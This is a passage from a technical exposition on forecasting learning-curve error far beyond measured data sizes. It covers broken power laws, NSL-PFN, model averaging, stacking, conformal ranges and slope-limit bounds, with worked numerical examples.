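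Suppose a forecaster has measured the error at up to 25,600 examples and needs it at one million. The forecaster can reject a family that already fails to fit, but can't confirm that a family that fits so far will keep fitting beyond the last anchor.

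## Ranges that allow for a wrong family

A range for a size far beyond the last anchor should allow for the possibility that the curve family fails there. Most ranges do not. Zhao and Ren, for instance, draw a 90% band that widens with distance from the measured runs, but they hold the floor fixed and assume a power law throughout. A forecaster can instead choose a wider family, combine several families, or measure how far similar forecasts have missed in the past. Each approach still requires an assumption about the unmeasured part of the curve.

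### Broken power laws

A broken power law is a series of power laws joined by smooth bends, called breaks. Ethan Caballero and three co-authors proposed it for neural networks in 2022. With one break, the formula is

error = c + a × n^(−b) × [1 + (n/d)^(1/s)]^(−Δ × s)

When n is far below the size d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with a floor. When n is far above d, the last factor is close to (n/d)^(−Δ), so the exponent changes from b to b + Δ. How gradual the change is depends on s. Each further break adds a factor with its own d, s and Δ, so a curve with k breaks has 3 + 3k parameters. If b + Δ is negative, the error rises after the break. A curve with two breaks can therefore fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent.

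Even if the family includes curves with a late break, early measurements may not reveal the break. Suppose the exponent is 0.2 up to a break at 100,000 examples and 0.5 afterwards. By one million examples, the break has roughly halved the excess error. At 25,600 examples, a sharp break (s = 0.1) changes the excess error by less than one part in ten million, while a gradual break (s = 1) lowers it by 6.6%. A forecaster with precise measurements could detect the gradual break but not the sharp one.

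### NSL-PFN: a prior with breaks and rises

Lee and colleagues put many shapes into a single prior. Their system, NSL-PFN, works like LC-PFN, but they trained it on 1.6 million artificial curves of three kinds:

- curves that fall without a break
- curves that fall throughout but have one to three breaks
- curves that fall, rise and fall again

Each falling segment follows either a shifted power law or a curve that starts with a plateau. The network doesn't need the number of breaks in a new curve as an input.

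They tested it on 16 real double-descent curves. The table compares it with LC-PFN and with Monte Carlo sampling for three formulas. Their calibration measure is the average squared gap between the stated confidence level and the share of results inside the range. The last column shows its square root.

| Method | Average log score | Typical error of central forecast | Typical gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
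| Power law without a floor | −10.6 | 12% | 41 points |
| Power law with a floor | −10.8 | 12% | 49 points |
| Broken power law | 1.25 | 5% | 46 points |
| LC-PFN | 1.32 | 7% | 39 points |
| NSL-PFN | 2.57 | 3% | 29 points |

The simple power laws scored so badly mainly because their ranges were too narrow. A forecaster whose typical miss and stated standard deviation were both 12% would average a log score of about 0.7 for error rates near 100%, and a higher score for lower error rates. Adding a floor didn't help, because a power law with a floor still can't rise.

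NSL-PFN had the best calibration of these methods, but its typical gap of 29 points is still large. A 90% range that contained only 61% of the results would have a gap of that size. NSL-PFN also had the smallest gap on two of the other three collections of curves. On the third, image classifiers, Monte Carlo with a single formula that allows for an early plateau did better.

The test may also make NSL-PFN look better than it is. Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by hand until its curves resembled real ones from several domains, and 16 curves is a small sample.

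The wider prior makes predictions worse when the true curves are simple. Lee and colleagues trained versions of the network with and without breaks and rises in the prior. On language curves, adding these shapes lowered the average log score from 2.92 to 2.77 and increased the typical error from 1.5% to 1.9%. On the double-descent curves, it raised the score from 1.20 to 2.57. In a collection of only these two types of curve, the wider prior would have the better average score if more than about one curve in ten showed double descent.

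### No future breaks on falling curves

Lee and colleagues chose not to model future breaks when the measured part of a curve ends on a downward slope. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after a fall, so allowing for every possibility would give very wide ranges and poor forecasts. In training, when a falling curve had breaks, they cut it only within its last segment, so the network never had to predict another break. They cut double-descent curves only during the rise or the final fall.

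A rising curve gives more information, because NSL-PFN assumes that the error will eventually come down again. It therefore predicts a later fall, at an uncertain point. A broken power law fitted to measurements that end on a rise predicts that the error will keep rising forever.

In the most common situation, someone has a steadily falling curve and wants to know whether to buy more data. Because of this choice, the range they get assumes that the current segment continues. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the measurements stopped during the first fall of a double-descent curve, and NSL-PFN did not predict the rise. They consider this case inherently unpredictable. NSL-PFN does allow for a late drop after an initial plateau, because one of its falling formulas has that shape.

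### More flexible formulas can forecast worse

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends broken power laws to several inputs at once, such as model size, dataset size and number of training steps. They fit the formula by least squares on logarithms, so it gives a single forecast without a range. It extrapolated better than the other formulas compared on 61% of 23 image tasks and 89% of 9 language tasks.

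The full formula forecast better than some simpler versions of itself. Caballero and colleagues prove that each of these versions, with enough breaks, can match any curve the full formula can produce as closely as desired. The simpler versions forecast worse because they include fewer rules about how curves behave, such as how a curve approaches its floor. A family's flexibility therefore doesn't determine how well it extrapolates.

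They also used a noiseless simulation to look for the limit of what such a formula can predict. Even without noise, they needed measurements close enough to a break to forecast past it.

Bryant and Liu (2026) report less favourable results for broken power laws in *Practical Scaling Laws*. In each of nine sets of runs, they left out roughly the 10% that used the most computing and predicted those runs from the rest. A broken power law with two breaks did worse than the ordinary Chinchilla formula on seven of the nine sets. On the Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 6.7%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. The test put broken power laws at a disadvantage, because Bryant and Liu combined model size, data and computing into one number before fitting the broken power laws.

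Their own formula has eight parameters and keeps the loss between a floor and the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Its typical error on the Chinchilla runs was 0.8%, and it had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests across the nine sets. It can't reproduce the peak in double descent, so a forecaster who expects one would need another formula.

### Averaging over several families

A forecaster who can't choose between families can give each a weight and combine their predictive distributions. Suppose family k has weight wₖ, and its forecast has mean mₖ and variance vₖ. If m̄ is the weighted average of the means, the law of total variance gives

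variance of the combined forecast = sum of wₖ × vₖ + sum of wₖ × (mₖ − m̄)²

The first sum is the average variance within the families. The second is the variance between their forecasts, which a range from a single family leaves out.

In the missing-floor example with 10% noise and one run at each size, the power law without a floor typically forecasts 6.5% at one million examples, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. With a floor, the forecast is 10.1% and the standard error is 1.3 points. If both families have a weight of one half, the combined forecast for the true curve is 8.3%, and its variance is

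(0.8² + 1.3²)/2 + 1.8² = 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4

Almost three quarters of the variance comes from disagreement between the families. The middle 95% of the combined distribution runs from about 5.2% to 12.2% and contains the true error of 10.1%. With ten runs at each size, the variance within the families falls to about 0.1, but the variance between them stays at 3.2 if the weights stay equal.

The disagreement term covers only the families on the list. A logarithm fitted to the same nine errors forecasts 3.5% at one million. Averaging it equally with the power law without a floor gives 5.0%, which is further from the truth than the power law alone. Neither family has a floor, so the combined range doesn't allow for one.

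### Why Bayesian averaging settles on one family

In standard Bayesian model averaging, each family's weight is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability density of all the measurements, averaged over the family's prior for its parameters.

These weights work well if one of the families is right. In the missing-floor example, one run at each size typically favours the family with a floor by about 4 to 1, and ten runs favour it by nearly 2 million to 1, before a modest penalty for the extra parameter. The variance between families disappears because the forecaster has found the correct one.

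If all the families are wrong, the weights still tend to settle eventually on the family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, just as the posterior within one family settles on the closest curve (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*).

Suppose the list contains only flat lines and power laws without a floor. At one million, the best flat line gives 13.3% and the best power law gives 6.5%. An equal mixture would average 9.9%, close to the true 10.1%. But one run at each of the nine sizes favours the power law by about 40 million to 1, so Bayesian averaging gives almost the same narrow range around 6.5% as the power law alone.

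The weights can also depend heavily on priors that hardly affect the forecasts. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to be between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 barely changes the estimate, but it makes the model about ten times less probable. A very wide prior for the floor could therefore make a family with a floor look implausible.

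### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate on results left out of the fit. For predictive distributions, it has four steps:

1. Leave out one measurement and fit every family to the others.
2. Record the probability density that each family gives to the measurement left out.
3. Repeat this for every measurement.
4. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that give the mixture the highest average log score on the measurements left out.

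Suppose family A gives a density of 4 to each of six measurements and 1 to each of four others, while family B gives 1 to each of the six and 4 to each of the four. Bayesian averaging in effect multiplies these densities, giving 4⁶ for A and 4⁴ for B, so it favours A by 16 to 1. With ten times as many measurements in the same pattern, the ratio is about a trillion to 1.

Stacking instead chooses the weight w for family A that maximises

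6 × ln(4w + 1 − w) + 4 × ln(w + 4 × (1 − w))

The maximum is at w = 2/3. Ten times as many measurements would multiply the whole expression by ten and leave the best weight unchanged. Family B keeps a third of the weight because it predicts some results much better than A does.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) uses stacking to combine statistical models written by a language model. There is no reason to expect the true model to be among them, and Bayesian weights can concentrate on a single wrong one. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that stacking approaches the best Bayesian forecast when a true model exists but is missing from the list. The proof does not cover cases where nobody can specify the true model, which is the usual situation with learning curves.

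Stacking has another weakness when used to extrapolate. Most of the measurements left out have neighbours on both sides, so the weights mainly reflect how well each family interpolates. A forecaster could instead base the weights on how well each family predicts the larger anchors from the smaller ones. This still assumes that the families that do best over that distance will also do best further out.

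Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that contains all the others, instead of giving each model a separate weight. This is easy for power laws with and without a floor, since a power law without a floor is just one whose floor is zero. It is harder for families with very different formulas.

### Ranges from past forecast errors

Conformal prediction builds a range from the errors of earlier forecasts and doesn't require the formula to be right. Suppose a forecaster has 19 past errors and is about to make another forecast. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 20, it has a 95% chance of not being the largest. A range that extends above and below the new forecast by the largest past error therefore has a 95% chance of containing the new result.

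This argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Errors in forecasts for nearby and distant sizes are usually not exchangeable, because the distant forecasts tend to miss by more.

Bryant and Liu use conformal prediction because they consider a bootstrap range too narrow for a new result. The bootstrap range leaves out the noise in the new run and any systematic error from a wrong formula.

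To make the past errors more like those of a real extrapolation, they imitate one repeatedly:

1. Sort the runs along the axis to be extrapolated, such as the amount of computing.
2. Make a cut 40% of the way through the sorted runs.
3. Fit the formula to the runs below the cut.
4. Divide the runs above the cut into slices of 10%.
5. Predict the loss of every run in those slices.
6. Record each error as log(predicted loss) − log(actual loss).
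7. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat steps 3 to 6, stopping when the cut passes 85%.

For a 90% range, they take roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors, which we can call q₋ and q₊. If the formula fitted to all the runs predicts a loss L, the range is

from L × e^(−q₊) to L × e^(−q₋)

The range does not have to be centred on the forecast. If earlier forecasts were usually too low, most of the range lies above the new forecast.

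The missing-floor example shows both the benefit and the limit. Suppose a forecaster fits a power law without a floor to the first four of the nine noise-free anchors, then to the first five, six and seven, each time predicting the remaining anchors. This gives 14 errors, and every forecast is too low, by 6% to 34%. Fourteen errors are enough for an 80% range, which runs from the smallest error to the largest, but a 90% range needs at least 19. The table applies the 80% range to forecasts from all nine anchors.

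| Training size | Power-law forecast | 80% range from past errors | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 9.1% | 9.7% to 13.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 7.0% to 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 16,000,000 | 4.8% | 5.1% to 7.3% | 10.0% |

At one million examples, the range just misses the true error, which is much better than a zero-width range at 6.5%. At 16 million, it misses by a wide margin. The longest forecast that produced the past errors covered five doublings, from 800 to 25,600 examples. One million is about 5.3 doublings beyond the last anchor, and 16 million is more than nine.

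*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that a conformal guarantee holds on average over cases like those used for calibration and does not control extrapolation beyond them. Even within the tested distances, the formal guarantee doesn't fully apply to Bryant and Liu's procedure, because their largest runs appear above every cut and the same run therefore contributes several related errors. Bryant and Liu plot 90% ranges for held-out runs but don't report their coverage. The ranges are wider for datasets that the formulas fit poorly.

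### Limits on the slope outside the data

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, replace the formula with an assumption about slopes. In its simplest version, the curve is never steeper or shallower outside the data than it is somewhere inside. If the steepest downward slope in the data is s₁, the shallowest is s₂, and x₀ is the last measured point, then at a later point x

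f(x₀) + s₁ × (x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + s₂ × (x − x₀)

The method calculates such limits from every measured point and keeps the tightest. Other versions limit the curvature instead. For a confidence interval, the forecaster also allows for the uncertainty in both limits. An 80% prediction interval runs from the lower limit for the 10th percentile of the results to the upper limit for the 90th.

Pfister and Bühlmann tested 80% prediction intervals on two datasets. In one, they predicted the mass of a tree's leaves from the size of its crown, and in the other, the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements. When they held out random cases, standard and conformal intervals both had good coverage. When they held out whole ranges of crown size or shell length, both kinds contained too few results in some tests. Their own intervals kept their coverage but were somewhat wider than necessary.

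Learning curves are harder because they can keep flattening. Suppose we know the curve in the missing-floor example exactly from 100 to 25,600 examples. On logarithmic axes, its slope changes from −0.25 to about −0.03 over that range. The limits at one million examples are 4.3% and 9.5%, which exclude the true error of 10.1%. The assumption fails because the curve becomes flatter beyond 25,600 examples than it is anywhere in the data.

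A forecaster can fix this by allowing any slope between −0.25 and zero, which assumes only that the error never rises and never falls faster than it already has. The range at one million is then 4.3% to 10.6%, which contains the true error. Pfister and Bühlmann suggest combining their method with shape assumptions like this one. They also point out that every guarantee for extrapolation relies on a condition that the data can't check. Here, a later drop steeper than any so far could still take the error below the range.

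### Safe ranges and useful ranges

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose expanding the dataset to one million examples is worthwhile only if the error there is below 12%. The range from 4.3% to 10.6% is more than six points wide, but it is entirely below 12%, so it supports buying the data. If the purchase is worthwhile only below 9%, the same range is inconclusive because it includes values on both sides of 9%. The power law without a floor gives an interval from 5.1% to 8.4%, which wrongly supports buying.

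More data can narrow the wide range, but only slowly. A run at 102,400 examples would narrow it to 5.8% to 10.3%, which still includes 9%. The forecaster would need a run at more than 600,000 examples to rule out an error below 9% with the slope limits alone, and most of the money would be spent by then.

Assuming a power law with a floor is much cheaper because it requires no new labels. With 10% noise and ten runs at each of the nine sizes, the 95% confidence interval at one million is about 9.3% to 10.9%, which correctly supports deciding against the purchase. But this interval would be wrong if the curve had a late break, while the slope limits would still hold for many such curves.

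Caution can waste computation when a simple formula is right. Uslu and colleagues made accurate forecasts for jet classifiers from runs at ten computing budgets, using a formula that didn't allow for breaks. Their forecasts went far beyond the largest of those budgets, where slope limits would have given a much wider range. Someone who insisted on the wider range might have done intermediate runs that turned out to be unnecessary.

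A forecaster can also use the range to choose the next run. Starting from four measurements on each curve, Lee and colleagues repeatedly added the point where the current forecast was least certain. With points chosen this way, a version of NSL-PFN trained to interpolate as well as extrapolate generally made better predictions than the other methods. But the rule doesn't account for the cost of each run, and for most people paying for runs, the most uncertain point is also the most expensive.

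One practical approach is to calculate a narrow range from the preferred formula and a wide one from weaker assumptions. If both ranges are on the same side of the threshold, the choice of formula doesn't affect the decision. If the wide range includes the threshold and the narrow one doesn't, the buyer is relying on the formula and can compare the cost of being wrong with the cost of a larger run.
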